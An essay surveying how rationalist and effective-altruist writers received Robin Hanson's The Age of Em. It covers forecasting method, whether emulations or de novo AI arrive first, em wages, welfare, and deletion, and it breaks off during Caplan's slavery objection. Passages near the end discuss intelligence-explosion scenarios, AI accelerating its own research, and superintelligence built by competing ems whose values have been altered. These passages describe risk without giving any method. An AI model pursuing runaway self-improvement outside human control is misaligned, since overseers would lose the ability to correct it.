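# How rationalists and effective altruists received Robin Hanson's The Age of Em, 2016 to 2017

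## The book's forecast and the readers who took it up

Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em: Work, Love and Life when Robots Rule the Earth* forecasts a society in which software copies of human brains do nearly all the work. Hanson, an American economist, taught at George Mason University and was a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He had degrees in physics and philosophy and had spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA.

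Some of the book's closest readers were rationalists and effective altruists, two overlapping communities. Rationalists are a loose, mostly online group interested in how to reason well and in the long-run effects of artificial intelligence. Many of them already knew Hanson from his blog Overcoming Bias. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote there alongside him before starting LessWrong, the rationalists' forum, according to the wiki article *Robin Hanson*. Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Readers in both groups mostly admired the book, but they argued over whether its world would ever arrive and whether anyone should want it to.

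### The scenario

Hanson starts from whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in fine detail and running a computer model of it that behaves like the original. He calls a working emulation of a particular person's brain an "em". Speaking to Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compared the idea to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can watch the old program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same job, or she can write an emulator that lets the new computer run the old program unchanged. Hanson expects human minds to be moved onto computers the second way, which works even if nobody understands the program.

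An em keeps the memories and mental habits of the person it emulates, but it is also a file, and Hanson (2016) draws most of his conclusions in *The Age of Em* from that fact. Anyone with spare hardware and access to the file can copy it. The copy starts out identical and then has experiences of its own. "Spurs", copies that begin at the start of a workday and end or retire when it finishes, do most em work. Hanson expects ems to regard the end of a spur as a stretch of life they chose not to remember, not as a death. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, gave an example in *Book Review* on his blog, Slate Star Codex. A surgeon em sleeps for one night, and the hospital saves that rested state. When the running copy tires, the hospital deletes it after the current operation and starts again from the saved one, so the surgeon never needs a second night's sleep.

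Ems can also run at different speeds, at a cost roughly proportional to the speed. Hanson's typical worker is a "kilo-em", who thinks a thousand times faster than a human. A robot body that such a mind could control naturally would be about a millimetre tall. Kilo-ems who want to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay must be within 15 kilometres of each other, so they crowd into a few hot, dense cities. Cooling pipes take up about half the volume of these cities.

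Since employers can copy the best worker, they have little reason to copy anyone else. Hanson expects most wages to go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one exceptionally productive person. Competition among so many copies pushes pay down to roughly the cost of the hardware. Biological humans can't earn wages, but they own property and shares from before, and in an economy growing this fast even modest savings become a fortune. Hanson's "reasonable hope" is that ems will treat these humans much as people today treat retirees.

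The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Hanson estimates that the em economy would double every month, which would make it about four thousand times larger after a year. He expects the era to last only a year or two in calendar time. A kilo-em, which runs a thousand times faster than a human, would experience that as one or two thousand years. Hanson says little about what comes afterwards.

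### How Hanson built the forecast, and how far he trusts it

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap and then applies standard findings from physics, economics, psychology and other fields to one topic after another. If one outcome looks clearly most likely, he picks it. If several look about equally likely, he picks the one that is simplest to analyse, and he usually assumes competitive markets with light regulation. He keeps his choices consistent with one another so that they form a single scenario.

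Alexander quotes a typical passage about work breaks. Mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute, so workers need to spend roughly a tenth of the day on breaks, no more than an hour or two apart. Hanson concludes that employers will design many em tasks to take about an hour, and that many spurs will last about that long.

The book's forecast assumes that brains will remain too poorly understood for anyone to redesign them beyond small tweaks, and that de novo AI (artificial intelligence built without copying a particular brain) will still be less than halfway to human level when ems arrive.

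Hanson gave his exact scenario a chance of "much less than one in a thousand". He expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% unconditionally. These two percentages don't directly give his odds on emulation, because both are lower bounds and he also hoped to be useful about futures that merely resemble his. If the percentages were exact and the analysis were worthless whenever the assumptions failed, they would put the chance that the assumptions hold at about one in three.

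### Who wrote where

The discussion started before the book went on sale. Peter McCluskey, a private investor, published his *Book review* on the blog Bayesian Investor on 24 May 2016. He thought the scenario was worth studying even if its probability was much below 50%, and he found it odd that the book gave the future of democracy less than twice as much space as the future of swearing.

Alexander's review followed on 28 May and drew 520 comments, far more than any other discussion of the book covered here. He was among the writers rationalists read most. He wrote that Hanson had influenced his thinking more than almost anyone, and said he had turned down Hanson's offer of a debate. Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias. Anders Sandberg, a futurist and computational neuroscientist who had worked extensively on the feasibility of emulation, published a review within days of Alexander's. By the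 first week of June, Hanson was answering a batch of critics, including all three reviewers, in *Age of Em Criticism*.

Bryan Caplan, a libertarian economist and Hanson's colleague at George Mason, came to the book from outside the rationalist and effective altruist communities. He doubts that software can be conscious. On publication day, 1 June, he welcomed the book at Econlib as "hard social science fiction", meaning a story that obeys the known laws of social science, but called some of its claims "insane". About a week later he posted ten objections. The two men traded posts through June and July, then debated on 17 October at the Soho Forum, a debating series. The recording's title gives the resolution as *Robots will eventually dominate the world*. Caplan is relevant here because Hanson, in *Caplan Debate Status*, grouped his fears with Alexander's. Hanson thought both men believed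 that competition tends towards hell unless something like strong moral feeling holds it back.

There was much less discussion on LessWrong. The forum's *Whole Brain Emulation* tag page has only a few entries from these two years: an August 2016 post on reaching superintelligence through emulation (33 comments), a March 2017 post on how the prospect of uploading might reward unethical behaviour (40 comments), and a July 2017 essay, "Developmental Psychology in The Age of Ems" (no comments). A 2013 thread on whether emulations would be conscious had drawn 177 comments. The page also has a copy of Alexander's review with six comments, but a copy can carry the original's date even if it was added later, so those comments aren't evidence of interest in 2016. The tag page also misses untagged posts, but the main conversation plainly took place on personal blogs.

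Effective altruists left even less discussion behind. The EA Forum listing for August 2016 has no post on the book, only a recording of a conference panel on forecasting that included Hanson, and nobody commented on it. Their most tangible response was a three-year grant to Hanson, which the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder close to the movement, recommended in June 2016. It came to $277,435 after a small addition in 2017. In *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios* (2016), Open Philanthropy called the book "a thoughtful analysis" but disagreed with some of its claims. The grant paid for a similar study of a different future, in which AI grows out of the steady accumulation of ordinary software. Hanson wrote in *AI As Software Grant* that nobody had funded his futurist work before, including during the years he spent on the book.

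These readers' opinions were unrepresentative. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that most people found the book too weird and a minority of technology enthusiasts found it not weird enough, but only the enthusiasts tended to review it. He had heard privately of many people who planned to cover the book until they realised what it was about.

### Whether anyone can forecast like this

Hanson defended long-range forecasting by pointing to past successes. One was an article from 1900 in which the engineer John Watkins described life a century later. Alexander judged only eight of its 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins foresaw cameras that send pictures across the world, but he also predicted strawberries as large as apples, the extermination of all insects, and an English alphabet without C, X or Q. Alexander thought Hanson's other examples didn't help his case much, because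 they were forecasts only 10 to 30 years ahead and mostly of simple quantities.

Eight correct predictions out of 28 is one reader's generous tally of one article, so it can't give a success rate for the whole genre. Watkins's wrong prediction that English would drop some letters because they were inefficient is more damaging, because Alexander pointed out that Hanson often reasons the same way, assuming that stronger competition will push future people towards the best institutions. These include some that Hanson has promoted for decades, such as prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts.

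The political scientist Henry Farrell raised much the same doubt on the blog Crooked Timber. He argued that real markets converge on efficient arrangements slowly and unevenly, and that politics and imitation explain much of the convergence there is. Hanson replied in *Henry Farrell on Age of Em* that nobody can forecast a particular day's weather months ahead, but a scientist can say how a change in the atmosphere will shift the climate. He claimed to be predicting the social equivalent of climate, and said Farrell had mistaken one point in a wide distribution for a confident bet. This is a fair defence of the book's broad claims about wages and cities, but a weaker defence of its two pages on how ems will swear.

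Sandberg gave the most thought to what a single detailed scenario is for. Scenario planners normally write several to map the range of possible outcomes, because any single forecast will almost certainly be wrong. Critics of scenario planning warn of the conjunction fallacy, the habit of finding a story more believable as it gains detail, although each added detail can only make the whole less probable. Twenty independent details that are each 90% likely have only a 12% chance of all being true. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Sandberg called Hanson's scenario a vivid prototype from somewhere in the middle of the possibilities, rather than an ordinary forecast or a map of the whole range. He thought it made people think about the future as concretely as they think about next week. He suggested using it to look for the smallest change in the assumptions that would radically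 change the outcome. He also thought Hanson had done too little to show that emulation is plausible.

Caplan ran a crude version of Sandberg's test. He had argued that employers would copy the most docile people they could find and keep them as slaves, which would make at least 90% of Hanson's details wrong. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions* on his blog Bet On It, Caplan drew them from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and judged 80% of the claims wrong. Hanson, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, threw out four of the 23 items as misreadings, quibbles or non-answers and counted 12 disagreements among the other 19, or 63%. Six of the 12 came from Caplan's view that ems would be literally robot-like. Five pages is a tiny sample, and Caplan was scoring against his own expectations, while Hanson wanted a comparison with the academic literature.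 Even so, a different premise about what motivates ems led Caplan to reject about a third of the 19 claims.

Caplan's sharpest attack was on Hanson's forecast that the em economy would double in about a month, which he called Hanson's "single craziest claim" in his Econlib (2016) list of objections. Hanson had two arguments for the forecast. The first was that factories can already produce machinery worth as much as themselves within a few months. He cited a 3D printer that makes about half of its own parts in three days; if the other half took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in five weeks. The second was that growth sped up enormously when farming replaced foraging and again when industry replaced farming, and another jump of similar size would give a doubling time of between a week and a month. Caplan answered that zoning, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks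 would slow growth, and that he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's rate. Hanson replied that someone could have said the same before each of the earlier jumps. He's right that bottlenecks didn't stop those, but the one-month figure is still among the least secure numbers in the book, because two jumps make a very short series, which Hanson himself called "only a weak clue", and the printer estimate rests on a guess about the parts the printer can't make.

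Other critics doubted that social science could be applied to ems at all. Hanson collected their objections in *Social Science Critics*. The science fiction reviewer Jonathan Cowie didn't believe that findings about biological people would carry over to what is in effect machine code. Rafal Smigrodzki, writing on a mailing list, thought ems would soon redesign their own minds, after which research on humans would no longer describe them. Hanson replied that economic theory works reasonably well for very different nations and for people who lived thousands of years ago. He added that its formal models already describe alien creatures, perfectly rational agents who never forget or make mistakes, and that if such models help us understand humans, they can help us understand ems. As for redesign, he considered the brain a huge legacy system that wasn't designed to be easy to modify.

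One commenter on Overcoming Bias accepted this for economics, which the commenter expected to describe extraterrestrials too. The commenter did not accept it for claims about friendship or pair-bonding, because even a modest change in brain chemistry might upset them. Hanson answered that much of economics is robust enough to describe people who are taking amphetamines or have been castrated. That may be true, but the commenter had already accepted the economics, and Hanson's reply did not address the objection to the chapters on love and friendship.

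Alexander mostly did not dispute the book's social science. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson noted with pleasure that his best-known reviewer accepted "pretty much all its claims within its main focus", which was what would happen if cheap ems were the next great social change. Hanson said they differed on how likely that change is and how much the resulting civilisation would be worth, two side questions on which he claimed less expertise. This slightly overstates their agreement, since Alexander also expected employers to drug and alter ems until they were barely human, a prediction that falls within the book's main focus.

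## Whether brain emulations or de novo AI would come first

Hanson's scenario requires ems to arrive before anyone builds human-level AI by other means. If de novo AI comes first, employers have much less reason to copy brains, and most of the book describes a world that never exists. Alexander and McCluskey thought de novo AI would probably come first.

### The estimate from AI subfields

For several years, Hanson asked experienced AI researchers he met what share of the distance to human ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years. They usually said 5 to 10%, with no sign of acceleration. At that rate, the remaining 90 to 95% would take another 180 to 380 years. Hanson thought emulation would take roughly a century, so he concluded that ems would come first.

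On Slate Star Codex, Alexander gave Hanson's result as "at least 400 years", the slow end of the two to four centuries that Hanson gave on his own blog for a typical subfield. Ems would come first under either figure, as long as the rate stays constant.

A modest acceleration reverses the order. Suppose, for illustration, that the rate of progress doubles every twenty years. A subfield that covered 5% of the distance in the last twenty years would cover 10% in the next twenty, then 20%, then 40%. It would be three quarters of the way there after sixty years and would finish a few years later, so the wait shrinks from 380 years to under 70. For a subfield that starts at 10%, the wait shrinks from 180 years to under 50, and both subfields would finish before emulation does.

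The evidence against acceleration was thin. AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, lists about fifteen answers that Hanson collected up to 2017 in its *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014). The median is 5%, but the answers vary widely. Thore Husfeldt put progress on explanations that humans can understand at under 0.5%, while Claire Cardie put natural language processing at 20%. Boi Faltings thought constraint satisfaction, a kind of puzzle-solving under fixed rules, had passed human level twenty years earlier. The summary at the top of the page mentions only one researcher who saw acceleration, but the table below it has since grown. In the nine entries that now address the question, four researchers report acceleration, three report roughly none, all in 2012, and two report a slowdown.

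### Surveys, funding and the median subfield

Alexander's main complaint was that Hanson held the two technologies to different standards. Hanson's book acknowledged that published surveys of hundreds of AI researchers pointed to human-level AI in less than fifty years, but Hanson preferred his own informal conversations. For emulation, as far as Alexander could tell, Hanson hadn't asked any neuroscientists and relied on a few hopeful articles by futurists.

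In a second post about the book, McCluskey defended part of Hanson's method. Hanson wanted an outside view, an estimate based on the past record rather than on how the problem looks from within. Researchers can probably judge the last twenty years of their own subfield better than they can guess the date of a breakthrough. McCluskey checked the advice of the forecasting experts Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver and found that they would use both the outside view and the more rigorous survey rather than choose between them. McCluskey also noticed that Hanson's experts disagreed on whether progress was steady, speeding up or slowing down.

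A year later, a new survey gave McCluskey less reason to trust the formal method as well. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked most of its participants when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 45 years. It asked the rest when machines would be able to take over every occupation, and the corresponding figure was 122 years. McCluskey couldn't find a difference between the two questions that justified the gap. He suspected that researchers were telling people what they wanted to hear, predicting AI soon enough to interest funders and mass unemployment late enough to reassure voters. He widened his own 90% range for human-level AI from 10–300 years to 8–400 years. He added in a footnote that he meant years as the fastest ems would experience them, so the wait in calendar years would probably be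 far shorter than 400.

Later surveys gave earlier dates. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* describes one that covered 2,778 authors from leading AI conferences. Its date is about fifteen years earlier than the 45-year answer implies. Alexander was right about the double standard, but the survey answers couldn't have settled the dispute in his favour, because they shift by 77 years depending on how the question is worded.

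McCluskey also doubted that the typical subfield was the right thing to measure. A subfield can be a task, such as vision or language, or a method, and Hanson seemed to use the word in both senses. If a human-level AI must manage all of these tasks, the slower ones hold it back and the median is informative. But one good method can make the others obsolete, and slow progress in an abandoned method doesn't show how soon AI will arrive. McCluskey's example was genetic algorithms, which breed programs by mutation and selection and which neural networks were already overtaking. AI Impacts raised the further problem that some of the most important subfields may not exist yet.

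Hanson did not expect AI progress to accelerate even as the field attracted more money. He argued that extra research funding usually brings much less than a proportionate increase in progress, citing Alston and colleagues (2011). Alexander looked up the paper, which related government funding of agricultural research to crop productivity. He thought this was a weak basis for a claim about AI, especially since other work had found larger effects from private funding.

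McCluskey pointed out that Hanson made the same argument in three places in the book, and that Alexander had quoted the only one that left out a second source, Ulku (2004). Ulku studied total research spending in 30 countries and found that research raises innovation and that innovation raises income per head, but found no evidence that innovation grows in full proportion to research. That supports Hanson's claim about diminishing returns, but McCluskey didn't think it gave much support to Hanson's bolder prediction that AI progress would slow down.

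Diminishing returns don't imply a constant rate of progress. Hanson wrote on his blog that, where anyone has measured it, progress looks roughly proportional to the square root of the number of researchers. Under that rule, the rate of progress doubles every twenty years if research effort grows by about 7% a year. Spending on AI has grown much faster than that since 2016.

McCluskey called Hanson's denial that AI progress was accelerating one of the book's weakest claims. In 2017 he discussed a suggestion by the engineer J. Storrs Hall that AI progress had sped up about a decade earlier, when the work moved from universities to industry. McCluskey thought something important had probably changed in how quickly AI affected people's lives, but he was less sure that AI was approaching human intelligence any faster. As a caution, he cited hypertext, whose use grew rapidly in the early 1990s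 because the internet made it easy to distribute, though the software itself hardly improved.

Granting Hanson's assumptions about ems, McCluskey estimated about a 15% chance that Hanson was basically right about the timing of de novo AI. The condition matters because ems might speed up AI research. McCluskey expected them to be smarter than today's researchers, and probably faster.

### Whether emulation was a century away

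Hanson said that emulation needs cheap and powerful computers, brain scans that show which cells connect to which, and models of how each type of cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. According to the LessWrong post *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller had asked AI experts to choose one or more approaches that might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI chose brain emulation, but 46% of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence did. Neither group consisted of neuroscientists, so these answers don't fill the gap Alexander complained about.

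Alexander argued from history that de novo AI would come first. Engineers have usually built a technology before anyone understood the biology that does the same job. Cars don't use artificial muscle, the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings, and power stations don't copy the chemistry of cells. This is a good argument against learning how the brain works and then building an imitation, but it's weaker against Hanson, who wanted to copy the brain without understanding it. One reader of Alexander's blog noted that people rode horses for thousands of years before they built cars, without needing to understand muscle.

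But attempts to copy brains had also gone badly. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only about 300 neurons, yet in 2016 the OpenWorm project was still reluctant to say that its simulation behaved much like the animal. A $1.3 billion attempt to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had famously failed. Alexander added that nobody knew how much brain function depends on small molecules or on glial cells, which are the brain's non-neuronal cells. If it depends on them heavily, scans and models would have to capture far more detail than a map of connections.

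Readers of Alexander's review also argued about hardware. One predicted that a supercomputer of 2066 might run a single em for $100 million and ten megawatts of power. Alexander replied that the same computing power would cost fifty dollars by 2086. Others objected that engineers could still fit more transistors onto a chip, but each transistor no longer ran much faster. Commenter Peter Scott answered that this matters less for emulating a brain, because neurons all work at once and a computer can divide the job among many processors. That was a fair defence of Hanson, but cheap parallel chips help neural networks at least as much as they help brain emulation.

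The writer Calum Chace expected the first ems to be rough approximations of people. In *Chace on Age of Em*, Hanson agreed, but said the em era would begin only when ems became cheaper than humans for most jobs, and rough copies wouldn't be good enough for that. He wrote that a person on recreational drugs is a very good emulation of a normal human but still much less valuable at work. This sets a very high standard for emulation, which makes an estimate of a century look more optimistic.

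### The "comic book plot" and the length of an em era

Hanson also had to address the possibility that de novo AI would arrive suddenly. Some writers expected an intelligence explosion, in which an AI's ability rises rapidly once it can improve its own design. The slow average progress of many subfields would then be a poor guide to when de novo AI would arrive. Hanson wrote that a "local" explosion, in which one project races ahead of all others, "looks suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot", with a lone genius and a secret laboratory.

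Alexander was a little offended. He thought that without the villain and the genius, the idea was simply that some group, perhaps Google or a university, builds an AI that can edit its own code, and its intelligence then grows very quickly. He found this no stranger than Hanson's own expectation that civilisation would pass from humans to ems within a year or two. He suspected in turn that Hanson's future was full of human minds for a reason similar to the one behind the human pilots in *Star Wars*. The films put people in starfighters because audiences want to watch people, while real air forces were already moving towards drones.

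His answer works well against the complaint that the scenario is too sudden, but it doesn't address Hanson's doubt that one project could get so far ahead, since the em transition would be just as fast but would involve a whole economy. Chace called Hanson's insistence that ems would come first "dogmatic". Hanson replied that expecting one event first was no more dogmatic than expecting the other. That's true of the conclusion, but Alexander had objected to the evidence behind it, and Hanson didn't answer those objections in his reply to the review.

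Hanson answered readers who accepted that brain emulations (ems) would come first but thought the em era would be too short to study. They imagined a million ems, each a hundred times as productive as an average AI researcher and running a million times faster. This team would be a hundred billion times more productive than the thousand or so researchers who had worked on AI at any one time, and would get through three centuries of progress in a tenth of a second.

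Hanson replied on his blog that AI progress tends to keep pace with the overall economy. At today's growth rate, the economy would double twenty times in three centuries. If ems arrived when AI was halfway to human level, ten doublings would remain. These would take ten months if the economy doubled monthly, which a typical em would experience as about ten centuries. He didn't think a crash programme could shorten that period much, because most innovation happens outside formal research and adding researchers brings diminishing returns. The imagined team would also cost as much to run as a trillion ems at human speed, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for it. The cost is his strongest point, because the square-root rule alone wouldn't keep the em era from ending quickly. A hundred-billion-fold increase in effort would still shrink three centuries to about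 eight hours.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, raised a different problem in the comments on Slate Star Codex. In Hanson's timetable, de novo superintelligence arrives after about two years of ems, so the book stops just before the event that decides what happens to everyone. The outcome would depend on who built the superintelligence and how careful they were. Kokotajlo thought that fast-thinking ems could do safety work more cheaply than humans, but they would be competing fiercely, and some would have had their values altered. He found the prospect gloomy even if at least one superintelligence turned out decent enough to keep humans alive. On this view, ems coming first would delay the problem of superintelligent AI by a couple of years, and a society stranger than ours would then have to deal with it.

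### How things stand in late 2026

De novo AI became economically important first. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their ability by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled human. From 2019 to 2025, the task length that the best models could handle doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. METR's task lengths depend on rough estimates of how long humans take. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in those estimates could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

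At Hanson's constant rate, a typical subfield should have moved only 2.5 to 5 percentage points closer to human level in the decade since his book. Task length isn't the same as distance to human ability, but it doubled every seven months for six years, and that roughly thousandfold growth is very hard to reconcile with so small a step. The advance also took roughly the form McCluskey had warned about. Neural networks trained on language proved useful for programming, mathematics and much else, so Hanson could learn little about what was coming from the median of the old subfields.

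Brain emulation has also progressed, but researchers are still working on flies. In March 2026, Eon Systems showed a simulated fruit fly whose movements came from a software copy of 139,255 neurons. Each simulated neuron sums its incoming signals, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total is high enough. The fly walks and grooms itself, but Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that it can't form memories, because experience can't change the model's connections. An em with that defect couldn't learn a job or remember what its employer had just asked for.

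In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. It has about 166,700 neurons, while a human brain has around 86 billion, roughly half a million times as many. Researchers at Stanford plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, but will spend five years collecting training data, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. Hanson's estimate of a century for emulation could still prove right, since only ten years have passed.

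Belkin takes a similar view in *Lena, or the road not taken*, an essay about a short story in which uploaded brains do economically valuable work. Belkin argues that a sensible futurist at the start of the century would have bet against both brain emulation and AI, but that machine learning then produced digital intelligence while brain measurement did not. Some time after *The Age of Em* came out, Hanson still thought AI was at least a century away and unlikely to arrive without much warning, according to a summary of his views by AI Impacts.

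The argument about an intelligence explosion is still open, although AI now does some of the work of improving AI. METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which Zvi Mowshowitz summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. It saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, which counts against Hanson's main reason for expecting steady progress. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well the evidence supports this. A doubling of speed is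 also far from the runaway growth that Hanson mocked, and it happened at a large company with many researchers, which is closer to Alexander's version of the story than to the lone genius in a laboratory.

This changes the conditions under which an em economy could begin, but it doesn't test Hanson's account of how one would work, because no ems exist. Hanson assumed that employers would choose between ems and humans. Any ems that arrive now will also have to compete with de novo AI, which employers can already copy as often as they like, so his conclusions about em wages apply only if there is still work that ems can do more cheaply than other software.

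## Subsistence wages and whether ems would live well

Hanson expects any work ems find to pay very little. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander explained why by imagining Google hiring a thousand programmers. Today the company has to find a thousand people and pay each enough to turn down other offers. In the em economy, it can find one very clever, very hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times.

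### How copying lowers wages

Suppose the hardware for one em costs $100 a year and programmers earn $150. Anyone can then make $50 a year by copying a programmer, renting hardware for the copy and selling its work. As people make more copies, the supply of programmers grows and the wage falls until it is close to $100, when copying stops being worthwhile. A programmer then earns little more than the rent of her own hardware, which for an em is a subsistence wage. Changing occupation doesn't help her, because people have been copying the best workers in other occupations too.

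Bill Woolsey, who commented on Caplan's posts at Econlib, didn't see why anyone would want so many ems. In the older Malthusian story, sex led to more children and so to lower wages, until birth control broke the link. Ems aren't a by-product of something people enjoy. The $50 in the example answers this, since nobody has to want descendants as long as somebody profits from the copying. Woolsey also asked why the humans in charge would let so much of the world's output go into housing more ems. Hanson had already told him that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for ems means computers, energy, cooling, structures and communication. Hanson's reply describes the result but doesn't explain why human owners would allow it.

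Two early reviewers hoped for higher wages. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, suggested that copying oneself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. Hanson replied in *4 Age of Em Web Reviews* that if ems broke the taboo even as often as teenagers become pregnant, wages would still fall. A few willing ems would be enough, because copies of each could fill any number of jobs. The economist Peter St Onge put wages at ten billion times subsistence, arguing that ems would cost very little to run. Hanson thought St Onge couldn't imagine marginal productivity, the value that one more worker adds, being very low. Low running costs also weaken St Onge's case, because the cheaper an em is to run, the longer people can profit from making more.

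McCluskey asked how close wages would get to subsistence. He thought the book suggested wages 50% above subsistence rather than 1%, and worried that short summaries would hide the difference. Hanson hadn't given a figure because he didn't think he had a strong enough basis for one, but he offered a guess. He wrote that productivity at the 90th percentile is about twice that at the 10th in the United States, and about five times in the developing world. He expected the ratio among ems to shrink to 1.1 or 1.2. That might leave a typical em two spare hours a day, most of which it would spend competing for status, perhaps at work.

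A comment under McCluskey's review gives 10% above subsistence as the typical wage. The comment is probably Hanson's, since its writer admits he should have been clearer on the point and the figure fits Hanson's other guess. If a subsistence wage pays for 24 hours of running time, an extra 10% pays for another 2.4 hours. An extra 1% pays for 14 minutes and an extra 50% for 12 hours, so McCluskey was right that the difference matters.

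Even an em with tiny savings could retire by slowing down. In Alexander's example, an em costs $100 a year to run at full speed and has saved $10. At one-thousandth speed it needs a thousandth of the hardware, which costs ten cents a year. A bond that pays 1% on $10 also yields ten cents a year, so the em can live on the interest indefinitely. In general, the speed an em can afford is its savings times the interest rate, divided by the yearly cost of full speed:

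$10 × 0.01 ÷ $100 = 1/1000

At that speed, a week of experience takes about 19 calendar years. The retiree would experience the whole em era, which lasts one or two calendar years, as nine to eighteen hours. Alexander joked that faster ems would probably start a war and destroy the data centre within a couple of the retiree's minutes. His 1% is also very low for an economy that doubles every month. If the $10 grew as fast as the economy, it would be about $41,000 after a year, enough to run at full speed unless hardware rents rose as fast.

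### Whether poor ems would suffer

Low wages, suffering and the deletion of copies are separate concerns, though readers often treated them as a single complaint. An em could be poor without suffering, and an em that enjoyed its life could still lose something by being deleted.

Hanson's book predicted that wealth per em would fall greatly, but McCluskey thought it at least as plausible to describe ems as rich by today's standards with high living expenses. An em could have a virtual penthouse for almost nothing but would have to pay rent for every hour it ran. McCluskey didn't believe any objective unit of value could rule out either description.

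Caplan quoted and attacked a passage in which Hanson argues that ems would live well. Hanson says poor ems would spend much of their time working, but they needn't suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or grime. Automation would leave most of them with work that is at least modestly challenging, and poverty would be less humiliating because nearly everyone would be poor. They would have excellent entertainment and could look forward to a comfortable retirement once they were no longer competitive. Employers would also mostly have copied people who like hard work and don't miss leisure.

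Alexander described an arrangement that would make such workers happier still. One em, the "trunk", takes a holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays and starts work in a good mood, even though 99.9% of the company's ems are working at any moment. Whether a copy has a good life depends on whether it is the trunk having one hard day in an enviable life or a new person with borrowed memories, whose entire life is one shift.

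Hanson also reminded readers that almost all animals have lived near subsistence, as did almost all humans until a few centuries ago and as a billion people do today. Caplan asked whether middle-class American parents would feel better about their child's future poverty if someone told them that. Hanson replied that calling the fact worth remembering isn't the same as telling people not to worry. Caplan accused him of promoting the em world whenever he could and retreating to neutral description whenever anyone objected. The history shows that subsistence is normal but not that it's pleasant, so Hanson needs his claims about virtual comfort and the choice of workers to argue that ems would live well.

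Alexander accepted most of those claims but still disliked the result. He objected that low crime, ample food and full employment also describe *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society engineered to be content. He conceded that a utilitarian, who judges outcomes by the happiness they contain, would struggle to object to workers whom employers had selected for being happy to work eighteen hours a day. Hanson noted that Alexander gave the scenario low moral value while seeing it as full of happy, complex creatures. Hanson also answered Alexander's fear that leisure would vanish by pointing to the book's research on breaks and vacations.

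Those studies suggest that employers would allow some rest, but they don't address Alexander's deeper objection. Somebody's satisfaction with a job is usually evidence about the job, because she might have hated it. If employers copy only people who would be satisfied with almost any workload, the copies' satisfaction is mainly evidence of how employers chose whom to copy. A utilitarian can reply that the happiness is real however it came about. Alexander then has to say what else matters, and his answer was that people have complicated values beyond material security.

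### Whether ending a copy is a death

Alexander explained why ems might be as relaxed about deletion as Hanson expected. An em with a thousand other copies would feel that going to sleep and not waking up was like handing over to another version of itself. He added that whether this view is correct hardly matters for the forecast, because some ems will believe it and volunteer for short jobs that end in deletion. Employers will copy those ems, who will outcompete the ones who refuse.

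This is a good argument that the practice would be common, but not that it would be harmless. An economy that rewards people for holding a belief will contain many believers whether or not the belief is true. The ems' calm is therefore not enough to establish that the practice is harmless, just as their contentment is not enough to establish that their working lives are good.

How long a copy has lived also matters. A spur that ends after a day loses a day of experience, and Hanson's comparison with a forgotten evening is at least plausible. Alexander also described a retirement scheme in which thousands of copies pool their savings. When they retire, one copy chosen at random gets the money and the rest vanish. Those copies may have spent whole careers apart, with different friends and memories, so the survivor never had the experiences that the others lose. Somebody who accepts the end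 of a spur could still reasonably call this a mass death.

In some jobs, employers would have a reason not to delete ems anyway. James Oswald, another Econlib commenter, imagined switching on an em chef, asking for a recipe and switching it off. Hanson replied that in many jobs workers learn useful things about their customers, tools and suppliers. An employer who deleted such a worker every evening would lose that knowledge.

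### Caplan's docile slaves

Hanson's ems are happy workers who are free to quit, but Caplan thought a large majority of them would effectively be slaves. Given Hanson's premise that employers would copy only a tiny fraction of humanity, he asked why they wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. He also asked why ems' creators wouldn't threaten them with the pain and sudden death that Hanson had said ems could avoid.

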